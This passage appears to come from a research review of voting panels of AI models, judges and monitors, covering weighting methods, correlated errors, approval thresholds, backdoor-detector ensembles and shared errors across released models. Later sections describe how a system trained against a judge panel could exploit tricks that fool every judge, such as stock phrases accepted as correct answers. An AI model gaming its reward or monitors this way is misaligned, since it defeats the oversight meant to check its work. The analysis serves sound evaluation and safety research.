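| Inverse surprising popularity | 90.5% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
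| Best possible weights | 91.4% | 94.9% | 96.8% |

With two options, the inverse rule does worse than the best weights only because of one kind of two-against-two split. When the models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 oppose the other two, the log-odds weights favour the first pair, but the inverse rule narrowly favours the second.

### Four real models

The main test used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, which answered without explaining their reasoning. UltraFeedback asks which of two AI responses is better, and MMLU has four-option questions on 57 subjects. The data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, concern whether a mother will listen to her next recorded health message. The two ways of estimating accuracy gave identical results here, so they share a column:

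| Dataset | Questions | Plain vote | Inverse rule | Dawid and Skene | Estimated log-odds weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 56,380 | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.08% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 109,820 | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.10% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 11,785 | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.49% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The estimated weights beat the plain vote on all three datasets, by margins far too large to be chance. They beat the best single model by about half a point on two datasets and lost to it by 0.65 points on MMLU. The gains are probably so small because the models share errors. In the four-option simulation, independent models with accuracies from 60% to 90% reached 94.9% with the best weights. The real panel reached only 90.4%, even though it had one model at 91% and another at 89%.

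Much of the gain over the plain vote seems to come from ignoring the weakest model. When Ai and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with a much smaller Llama, the weighted accuracy stayed at 73.66% on UltraFeedback and 85.78% on ARMMAN. This would be expected if the weighted vote amounted to a majority vote of the other three models. An equal vote among four models also has the drawback that it can tie on two-option questions.

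The largest gain came on ARMMAN, where a panel of Phi-4 and three weak models scored 70.1% with equal votes and 84.3% with weights fitted to agreement rates. With those weights, Phi-4 apparently decided alone, since all four panels that combined it with GPT-3.5 scored 84.3%, whichever Qwen and Llama models joined them. The other method of estimating accuracy scored 68.5% with the same panel, worse than equal votes. Both methods are reasonable ways to learn weights without an answer key, but their scores differed by almost 16 points on the same votes.

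Such failures were rare. Across 16 panels on each of three datasets, the fitted weights beat a plain vote in 47 of 48 cases, and the other method in 46. But weighting did not make weak models useful. When all eight models voted, the better of the two methods scored 72.4%, 88.6% and 85.1% on the three datasets, below the best single model each time. The original popularity rule also beat a plain vote in 15 of the 16 UltraFeedback panels, although the paper's theorem ranks it last. The theorem assumes that a model's answers do not depend on the order of the options, but some of the weaker models favoured one position.

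### A subset chosen for shared mistakes

Ai and colleagues also looked at the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Weighted voting with the estimated weights scored 24.79% on these questions, and the plain vote scored 17.23%. The gap was 7.6 points, compared with about one point on the full set. Ai and colleagues suggest that their approach is particularly useful on harder questions.

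The selection of questions explains most of this gap. If two of four models share a wrong answer, at most two can be right, so a plain vote can at best tie. If ties are broken at random, the plain vote's score of 17.23% implies that about a third of these questions were 2–2 ties, of which weighted voting answered roughly 72% correctly. On the rest, the right answer had too few votes to win under almost any weights.

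The gap is about 1,050 questions, and the net gain on all of MMLU was 1,162, so the subset contains nearly all of the original gain in an eighth of the questions. This does not show that the weights work better on hard questions in general, and nobody could pick out the subset without knowing the right answers.

### Choosing members for the information they add

If weak members add so little, it may be better to choose the panel more carefully. Turkmen and colleagues prove that for independent models, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate ones. When models share errors, a less accurate model can be more useful than a near-copy of one already on the panel. Their algorithm builds a panel as follows:

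1. Start with the model whose verdict alone gives the most information about the right answer.
2. For each remaining model, estimate from labelled questions how much its verdict would reduce the uncertainty that is left once the panel's verdicts are known.
3. Add the model that reduces it most, and repeat until the panel is full.

A lookup table, rather than a set of weights, combines the verdicts. For each possible pattern of votes, the table returns whichever answer was right more often when that pattern occurred in the labelled data. This allows for any kind of dependence between the models.

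They tested the method on medical exam questions from MEDMCQA and on MMLU, after turning each question into true-or-false statements. They used 80% of the statements to choose the panel and fill in the table, and the other 20% to test it. The figures are error rates, averaged over 30 evaluations with different splits and sampling settings:

| Panel size | MEDMCQA, chosen for information | MEDMCQA, most accurate models | MMLU, chosen for information | MMLU, most accurate models |
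|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 17.4% | 14.8% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| 7 | 16.7% | 17.0% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| All (12 or 13) | 18.8% | 18.8% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The first row shows the best single model, chosen on the labelled 80% and tested on other questions. Every information-based panel of three to seven members beat it. The largest gains were 0.8 points on MEDMCQA, with five members, and 1.0 point on MMLU, with six. These gains are about as large as the variation between evaluations. On film reviews, where the models were already 92% to 96% accurate and their errors were very strongly correlated, the best panel reduced the error rate only from 3.5% to 3.3%.

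In a typical selection on MEDMCQA, the method first chose GPT-5-chat (83% accurate) and GPT-4.1 (82%), then Qwen3-235B (77%), Kimi K2 (76%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (73%). Ranking by accuracy would have put two more OpenAI models third and fourth. Error correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families, measured on hidden scores like those in the Gaussian model described earlier.

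Choosing models only for their disagreement works badly. A standard rule that rewards accuracy and penalises similar answers selected two models with accuracies of about 66% as the second and third panel members. Three-member panels chosen by this rule had an error rate of 23.1% under a plain majority vote, well above that of the best model alone.

Using every model was also worse than using one, partly because 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns of votes and the lookup table was built from only 8,000 labelled statements. A log-odds vote needs far less data, but with all the models it still had error rates of 18.2% and 16.1%. On MMLU, a plain majority of the six most accurate models had an error rate of 14.5%, so a simpler method would have achieved more than half of the improvement.

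### Predicting whether a second model will help

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) derives a formula that developers can use to predict whether adding a weaker model will help before they pay to run it. The formula covers pairs of models that each answer every question 24 times. Each of the stronger model's votes counts as 1, and each of the weaker model's votes has some other weight. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre funded the work at the Alan Turing Institute.

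The weaker model can help only on questions that it gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. Call their share of all questions r. It can do harm on questions where the reverse is true, and their share is exactly r + Δ, where Δ is the difference in accuracy between the two models. If the combined vote corrects a fraction α of the first group and spoils a fraction γ of the second, accuracy changes by roughly

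αr − γ(r + Δ)

This leaves out questions that both models get right or both get wrong, where the vote seldom changed the outcome.

Ali measured α and γ on 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The stronger model in each pair had 60% of the vote and the weaker one 40%. Across 45 pairs of open models, α averaged 0.338 and γ averaged 0.165. With these values, a second model helps if r is at least about as large as the accuracy gap. The two best models were right 69.0% and 67.9% of the time, and their r was about 7.2%. The formula predicts a gain of 1.1 percentage points for this pair, and the actual gain was 1.5.

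The main test was whether the same α and γ would also work on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and on a set of digital forensics problems. The models investigated the forensics problems with software tools in a sealed environment.

| Dataset | Questions | Pairs that gained, of 45 | Typical prediction error, in points | Rank correlation with actual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (used to set α and γ) | 3,000 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
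| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 11 | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| Forensics | 98 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.84 |

On GPQA Diamond, predicting no change for every pair would have given a smaller error, 1.7 points. The formula is therefore better at ranking pairs than at predicting the size of a gain. All three tests used the same ten models, so the results do not show how well the formula would work for other models.

The ordinary correlation between two models' errors predicted almost nothing. Two models with very different accuracies cannot have highly correlated errors, so a low correlation may only mean that one is much weaker than the other. Dividing the correlation by the highest value the two accuracies allow made it much more informative on SuperGPQA, but not reliably on the other two datasets.

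The formula requires labelled answers from both models, and those answers can often be used to measure the gain directly. With two answers from each model to each question, direct measurement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results, compared with 0.73 for the formula. The formula is most useful when each model has given only one answer to each question.

Choosing a separate weight for each pair also helped on new questions. Ali repeatedly chose weights on 40% of the SuperGPQA questions and tested them on the rest. On average, pairs scored 0.51 points above their stronger member with the chosen weights and 0.77 points below it with equal weights. For the two best models on GPQA Diamond, giving the weaker model any weight above zero lowered the score. On the forensics problems, the best pair gained 1.5 points, which came from two questions, when the weaker model had between a twelfth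 and a sixth of the stronger one's weight, just enough to break ties. Giving the weaker model four times the stronger one's weight lowered the score by 8.7 points.

The pairs that gained the most were not the most accurate. Ali's largest improvement on SuperGPQA was from 49.5% for GPT-OSS-20B alone to about 52.4% for the pair, while the best single model scored 69.0%. A panel that beats its best member can therefore still be a poor choice if a better model is available.

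### Cross-model consensus and trained verifiers

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared a plain vote among four models with trained verifiers, including two process reward models, whereas the earlier experiments compared panels with single models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and every method had to choose among their answers. The verifiers read the solutions and chose by best-of-N. The four jurors, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer was the jury's choice.

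| How the answer is chosen | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Process reward model, 72 billion | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| AceMath, trained on final answers | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM, which writes out its checks | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 26.8% |
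| Four-model vote | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice among the 12 | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The jury had or tied for the highest score on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the best verifier on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond could have been due to chance, and each AIME contest has only 30 problems.

The comparison also favours the jury in two ways. First, Liu used the verifiers only for best-of-N, although Kuang and colleagues' calibrated vote had beaten best-of-N on average with every verifier they reported in detail. Second, the jury had information that the verifiers lacked, because three other strong models had also attempted the problems. When the four models voted freely on AIME 2024, instead of choosing among Qwen's answers, they scored 70.0%. A perfect choice among Qwen's solutions would have scored only 56.7%, so the other models must have solved problems that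 Qwen missed in all 12 attempts, and one of them alone might have scored as well as all four together.

Liu compared panels of distinct models with repeated samples from one model of similar accuracy. The panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, a difference of four or five problems. This suggests that diversity helped, in addition to the strength of the models. Error correlations averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families.

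Liu's GPQA Diamond scores look too low. In Ali's experiment, ten smaller models scored between 53.5% and 88.1% on the same 198 questions when each model's answers were decided by a vote over 24 samples. Something in Liu's set-up, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered the scores, so they are weak evidence about how verifiers and juries compare in science.

A formula in the same paper estimates how often a whole jury will agree on one wrong answer. It assumes that each question has its own success rate p, which varies between questions enough to produce the observed error correlation, and that a model that errs gives one particular tempting answer with probability s. All M models then give that answer with probability

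sᴹ × (average of (1−p)ᴹ over questions)

Four models that are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on 0.8% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 12.3% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation and an s of 0.8, all four would give the same wrong answer to 5.1% of questions. Liu observed such unanimous errors on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA Diamond questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

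Unanimity was a strong sign of a correct answer in mathematics, but a weaker one elsewhere. On MATH-500, juries were unanimous on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro, unanimous juries were right only 70.2% of the time. The related formula for the jury's overall accuracy was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, but by 9.8 points on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53.1% and the jury scored 43.3%.

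Stopping when models agree can also reduce the number of model calls. On MATH-500, Liu ran two models first and called the other two only if they disagreed. This matched the full jury's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four.

### Whether the best member was known beforehand

Some of these comparisons chose the best model after seeing the test results, while others chose it on separate questions:

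| Test | Best member alone | Weighted or selected panel | When the researchers identified the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 73.1% | 73.7% | With hindsight |
| Ai and colleagues, MMLU | 91.0% | 90.4% | With hindsight |
| Ai and colleagues, ARMMAN | 85.3% | 85.8% | With hindsight |
| Turkmen and colleagues, MEDMCQA | 82.9% | 83.7% | Beforehand |
| Turkmen and colleagues, MMLU | 84.9% | 85.9% | Beforehand |
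| Ali, two best models, SuperGPQA | 69.0% | 70.8% | With hindsight, along with the weights |
| Ali, two best models, GPQA Diamond | 88.1% | No weight helped | With hindsight |

Choosing the best single model after seeing the test results favours that model in the comparison, while choosing the weights that way favours the panel. The first bias matters little for Ai and colleagues, because with tens of thousands of questions the model that scores highest is almost certainly the best or very close to it. The second matters more for Ali, whose 1.8-point gain on SuperGPQA came from the best of 25 weights. The fairest tests are those of Turkmen and colleagues, who fixed both the best model and the panels before testing them and found a gain of at most one point for the panel. Liu's comparison with verifiers gives no separate result for the strongest juror, and Liu acknowledges that the vote does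 not beat that juror when the models differ greatly in strength.

The experiments also differ in how much computing the best single model gets. Ai et al. and Turkmen et al. compared several models' answers with one answer from the best model, though the same total computing could have been used for more samples or longer reasoning from that model. Ali used a stronger baseline, a vote over 24 samples from the best model, and most pairs failed to beat it at the 60:40 split.

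A short test is often enough to find a model that is clearly better. With 100 labelled questions, a model that is right 85% of the time has about a 99% chance of outscoring an independent one that is right 70% of the time. Telling apart two models that differ by one percentage point would take thousands of questions, but choosing the wrong one would lower accuracy by only that point. This weakens Liu's argument that, because people rarely know in advance which model is best, a panel is useful even if it only matches its best member.

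## Experiments with panels of AI judges and monitors

Panels of AI judges usually do better than their average member but often do worse than their best one. Weighting votes to account for errors the judges share has raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others. In the largest test, correcting for shared errors helped less than setting the number of required approvals based on how serious each kind of error was.

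### Nine judges and their best member

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of small AI judges in place of one large one. According to the summary in *CARE*, a panel of three models with 7 to 35 billion parameters matched human ratings more closely than GPT-4 did, at about a seventh of the cost. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* instead describes a comparison between the panel and the average judge. Neither account shows that a panel beats its best member.

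*Nine Judges* makes that comparison for nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. In all three, 100 people had labelled every item, and their most common label counts as the right answer. RewardBench asks which of two AI responses is better. Each test used 1,000 items:

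| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Plain vote | Best judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI the judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel scored 4.5 points above the average judge and 0.2 above the best. This fits the favourable result from 2024 if that result compared the panel with the average judge.

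Choosing the best judge after seeing the results slightly overstates its accuracy, but with 1,000 items a lead of 6.5 points is too large to be luck. A bigger problem is that the best judge varies by dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it scored 68.3%, below the panel. Someone who wants to use a single judge therefore needs labelled examples of the task at hand to choose one.

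Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI were all pairs of judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each company had seven members but only 1.93 effective votes. Removing Gemini from the full panel raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it.

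### Ambiguous items and the independent prediction

Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be mistakes. If 51% of people choose one label and 49% choose another, nine judges who agree with the 49% are all marked wrong. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. On MNLI, all nine judges were marked wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these came from that third. On 22 of the 51 items, fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer.

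But ambiguity explains only part of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. *Nine Judges* also estimates the effective number of votes for ten human labellers by drawing labels independently from each item's 100 human labels, so any correlation between these simulated people comes from the items. The estimates, from 4.0 to 5.8 votes, imply correlations between 0.08 and 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 between the models.

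The gap between the real and simulated panels, 8 to 22 points on the three inference datasets, is harder to interpret. The simulation sorts items into three groups by how much people disagreed, measures each judge's pattern of mistakes within each group, and then draws the votes independently. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Finer groups would explain more, and with one item per group the simulation would copy the judges' real votes and the gap would disappear. The gap therefore shows only how far the real panels fall short of this particular simulation, and better weights could not be expected to close all of it.

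### Weights that could hardly change the result

*Nine Judges* reports that established methods of weighting closed at most 11% of the gap, and concludes that the problem lies in the judges rather than in how their votes are combined. These are the accuracies:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
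| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best judge alone | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The accuracy weights could hardly have improved the results. On MNLI they ranged only from about 0.64 to 0.72, so the four highest weights added up to less than the five lowest. Such weights can break ties but can't change any other result, and only 11 of the 1,000 votes were tied. Log-odds weights would have had nearly the same limitation. The close match between the first two rows is therefore weak evidence about weighting in general.

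The weights based on error correlations improved results on three datasets and worsened them on AlphaNLI. As described, they reduce shared error but don't reward accuracy, while the best weights for correlated scores depend on both. This may explain the worse result on AlphaNLI, although errors in the estimated correlations could also be the cause.

Giving the best judge all the weight is also a weighted vote, and it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The conclusion that no weighting can help is therefore too strong, even on these figures. Like the accuracy weights, this weighting needs labelled examples. An effective number of about two doesn't limit what weights can do, because the formula describes an equally weighted average, as the example of the copied voters showed. Still, the only weighting that made a large difference on these datasets was giving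 one judge all the weight, which means not using the rest of the panel.

### Thresholds for 28 judges

When judges approve or reject, a majority vote doesn't account for which kind of error does more harm. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* measures how much this matters. Its 28 judges ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They decided whether evidence supported a claim, whether a maths solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true. The faults were known; in the maths task, for example, half of the solutions each contained one arithmetic error that the researchers had planted. Each model judged all 1,557 items four times, which gave 174,384 votes.

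Repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 between their underlying scores, so taking the majority of three votes gained almost nothing over a single vote. Scores from open models in different families had an average correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. For judges that are right 80% of the time, a score correlation of 0.6 means a correlation of about 0.37 between votes, similar to the correlations among the nine judges.

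The researchers measured a committee's loss as the share of good items it rejected plus κ times the share of bad items it accepted. Here κ combines how common bad items are with how harmful it is to accept one, and it ranged from a quarter to four. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and measured losses on the other half. The first row below is the average for someone who ignores the judges and either accepts or rejects everything, whichever is cheaper for each κ:

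| Rule | Mean loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignore the judges | 75.00 |
| Majority | 60.25 |
| Threshold chosen for the costs, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Threshold chosen for the costs and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Choosing the threshold to suit the costs produced 82% of the total improvement over a majority vote. Modelling shared errors added 1.73 units of improvement, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 2.33. Both changes together reduced loss by 20% for committees that included different models, but by only 2% for committees of repeated votes from one model.

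The second adjustment is small on average but can matter a lot in a particular case. Suppose nine judges each approve 75% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones, half of all outputs are bad, and passing a bad output is four times as harmful as blocking a good one. If the judges are independent, the best rule requires six approvals. If their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the best rule requires eight, because six or seven approvals are then much weaker evidence. Requiring eight instead of six then lowers the loss from 87 to 71.

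All of these rules count every judge equally, so the experiment doesn't test weights for individual judges. Weighting each judge's approvals and rejections by its own hit and false-alarm rates might work better. The estimated correlations were also rough. In 77% of cases, the pairwise estimates for a committee could not all be true at once, and the researchers had to adjust them.

Larger committees helped on three of the four tasks. Increasing the number of judges from 3 to 25 cut the loss on fact-checking from 24.5 to 19.4, but raised the loss on mathematics, where many of the small models performed near chance, from 89.5 to 92.1.

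It is unclear whether judges should reason before they vote. On fact-checking, step-by-step reasoning lowered the mean correlation on bad items by 0.19 among 11 open models but did not clearly change it among the eight frontier models. In *Nine Judges*, reasoning raised the mean error correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### What unanimous approval proves

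The nine judges' votes on MNLI show how far an observer could trust each kind of split. This table leaves out the 11% of items on which the judges chose all three labels:

| Split | Items | Majority right | Majority right in the independent simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

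An 8–1 vote was wrong more than a fifth of the time, although someone who assumed the votes were independent would treat it as nearly certain to be right. A unanimous vote was still the best evidence available.

This is not guaranteed. As in the earlier example of a trick that fools all five monitors, a bad output may win every vote while a good one usually loses one or two. Take the nine judges from the threshold example and again suppose that half of the outputs are bad:

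| Correlation between the judges' scores | Chance the output is good after 8 approvals | After 9 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on both good and bad outputs | 82% | 93% |
| 0 on good outputs, 0.6 on bad ones | 87% | 72% |

Shared errors make unanimity suspicious only if models share them to different degrees on good and bad outputs. *State-dependent error correlations* found almost no such difference on average, though some pairs of models did share errors more strongly on bad outputs, mainly in fact-checking and truthfulness. Finding out whether a given panel has this problem requires labelled examples of both good and bad outputs.

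### Modelling why judges agree

Judges can agree because they recognise quality or because they reward the same irrelevant feature. Suppose one judge adds two points to any long answer and another adds one, and both otherwise score quality correctly. Doubling the second judge's score and subtracting the first's gives the quality score without the length bonus. If both judges added the same bonus, no weights could remove it without also removing the quality score. Weights can correct a shared bias only if some judges are more biased than others relative to how well they recognise quality.

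*CARE* tries to find such biases from the scores alone, in three steps:

1. It inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how two judges are related once all the others are taken into account.
2. It splits the result into a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of hidden factors that influence many of them.
3. It takes the strongest factor to be quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. A further rule, which helped when factors overlapped, subtracts the other factors.

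This version is called CARE-SVD. A second version, CARE-Tensor, uses the direct links to divide the judges into three groups that should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then estimates quality from how the groups' scores vary together, much as one can calculate the competence of three independent voters from how often they agree.

The third step is the weak point, because if the judges agree more about length than about quality, CARE-SVD will class length as quality. A small set of human ratings can help identify the right factor. On a set of conference papers with their reviews, one factor that CARE-SVD classed as a bias had a correlation of 0.49 with text length.

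The tests used 11 to 20 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the smallest average error on all six datasets with numerical ratings, between 3% and 25% below the strongest rival method. The headline error reduction of 26.8% is relative to majority voting on one dataset, where averaging the scores already gave most of the improvement.

On six datasets with two options, the results depended heavily on the version:

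| Dataset | Majority | Average score | Dawid and Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferred reply) | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better (better reply) | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer (safer reply) | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (preferred reply) | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
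| Summarize (better summary) | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

On the safety classification tests CivilComments and PKU-Safer, the better version of CARE beat a plain majority vote by 8.7 and 3.3 points. CARE-Tensor beat both the majority vote and the average score on all six datasets, while CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three, by as much as 8.3 points. Dawid and Skene's method lost about 15 points on both PKU datasets but helped on three others.

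These results show that weights can recover accuracy lost in a plain vote, at least when the judges are small and give scores rather than bare votes. But the comparison leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show that a panel is the best choice. The researchers already used labels for 15% of each dataset to choose CARE's settings. In a dataset of 5,000 items, that is 750 labelled items, easily enough to find a judge that is clearly better than the rest.

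*Nine Judges* argues that CARE would have the same limit as other weighting methods, because judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies. But judges can agree for hidden reasons unrelated to which company made them, and the correlations between pairs of judges on MNLI ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Neither paper tests CARE on a panel of frontier models.

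### Ensembles of backdoor detectors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour planted in an AI model and set off by a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme in which competing teams built backdoor detectors. Each detector examined a model and gave a probability that it contained a backdoor.

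The programme's evaluators combined the detectors in two ways. The first was LASSO, a linear regression that gives some detectors a weight of zero, and the second was a more flexible method called a support vector machine. They fitted both to one set of models with known answers and then scored them on a new set. The score is a loss that punishes confident mistakes, and always answering 50% gives 0.693. These are the losses on the new models:

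| Round | Type of model examined | Best single detector | LASSO | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
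| 8 | Question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Mixed text tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

One of the two combinations beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the models used for fitting, but in only five rounds on new models. In each of the other four rounds, the detector that had looked best on the fitting models also beat both combinations on the new ones, so the losses aren't explained by choosing the best detector in hindsight. Twice a combination did worse than always answering 50%. Some detectors' results were missing for the new models in rounds 1, 2 and 9, which may have contributed to LASSO's failure in round 2.

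Reese and colleagues use Condorcet's theorem to justify combining detectors, and expect that enough of them together would find nearly every backdoor. But the theorem requires independent errors, and the average correlation between detectors' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.87. Part of that correlation comes from detectors being right on the same cases. The teams also submitted many near-duplicate detectors, and the evaluators name similar detectors and overfitting as likely causes of the poor results.

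A different way of combining the same detectors worked better. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which can consult one detector when another gives a high probability and a third when it gives a low one. It can therefore follow rules that no fixed set of weights can express. The evaluators tried it in rounds 3 and 6:

| Detectors in the forest | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
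| All teams | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from all teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Best team only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Weakest team only | 0.380 | 0.329 |

In round 6 the forest beat the best single detector, which neither of the other two combinations had done. Adding weaker teams' detectors to the best team's cut the loss by more than a quarter in both rounds. In round 3, five well-chosen detectors did as well as all 17. Unlike the nine judges, detectors from different developers added different information. The developers' methods also differed more than those of companies that all train large language models on similar text.

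### Training a system against the panel

Judges also supply the reward when developers train AI systems. A reward model scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The system then learns whatever raises the score, including features unrelated to quality.

A panel averages out the mistakes of individual judges but keeps the ones they share. Suppose quality varies between outputs with a variance of 1. Each judge's score is the quality plus an error, also with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.4. The average of nine scores then has an error variance of (1 + 8 × 0.4)/9, or 0.47. If quality and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, the expected share of an unusually high score that reflects real quality is 1/(1 + 0.47), or 68%:

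| Judges | Share of a high score that reflects quality |
|---|---|
| One | 50% |
| Nine, correlation 0.4 | 68% |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.4 | 71% |
| Nine, independent | 90% |

This calculation describes picking high-scoring outputs from a fixed supply. Training can do more damage because it changes the supply. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a trick that fools every judge. The trick would hardly affect the panel's measured accuracy or correlations, but a set of 1,000 outputs would have a 63% chance of containing it, and choosing the highest-scoring output would then tend to pick it. Training would make the trick common, and the accuracy measured beforehand would no longer apply.

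*CARE* tested such tricks by giving judges the correct answer to a question and only a stock phrase as the reply to be marked. A majority of the judges accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time and "Solution" 56% of the time. A system rewarded by this panel could earn most of its reward without answering the questions. CARE-Tensor cut the false approvals to zero for two of the six phrases tested, but still accepted the other four between 37% and 50% of the time. Every reply was wrong, so the test can't show whether CARE-Tensor rejected more correct replies.

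Requiring every judge to approve, or using the lowest score instead of the average, protects against tricks that fool only some of the judges. Unequal weights can make training easier to exploit. If one judge has most of the weight, the system being trained can raise its reward by fooling that judge alone. If a judge has a negative weight, as in the example of the two judges who like long answers, the system can raise its reward by producing outputs that this judge dislikes. Weights fitted to ordinary outputs therefore need rechecking on the outputs that training produces, against correct answers from outside the panel.

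## Shared errors observed in released models and in practical use

Researchers chose the members of most panels in the experiments above, and those panels had fewer than 30 members. Surveys covering hundreds of released models show that models pick the same wrong answer far more often than they would if their errors were random, and that more accurate models tend to do this more. Majority voting added one percentage point in one system built for practical use and nothing in another.

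### How often models pick the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair, they looked only at the questions both models got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. This leaves out agreement on right answers, which would make any two accurate models look alike.

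| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer expected by chance | Same wrong answer observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The chance figure assumes that each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. It is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. On both leaderboards, at least 97.5% of pairs exceeded the chance figure.

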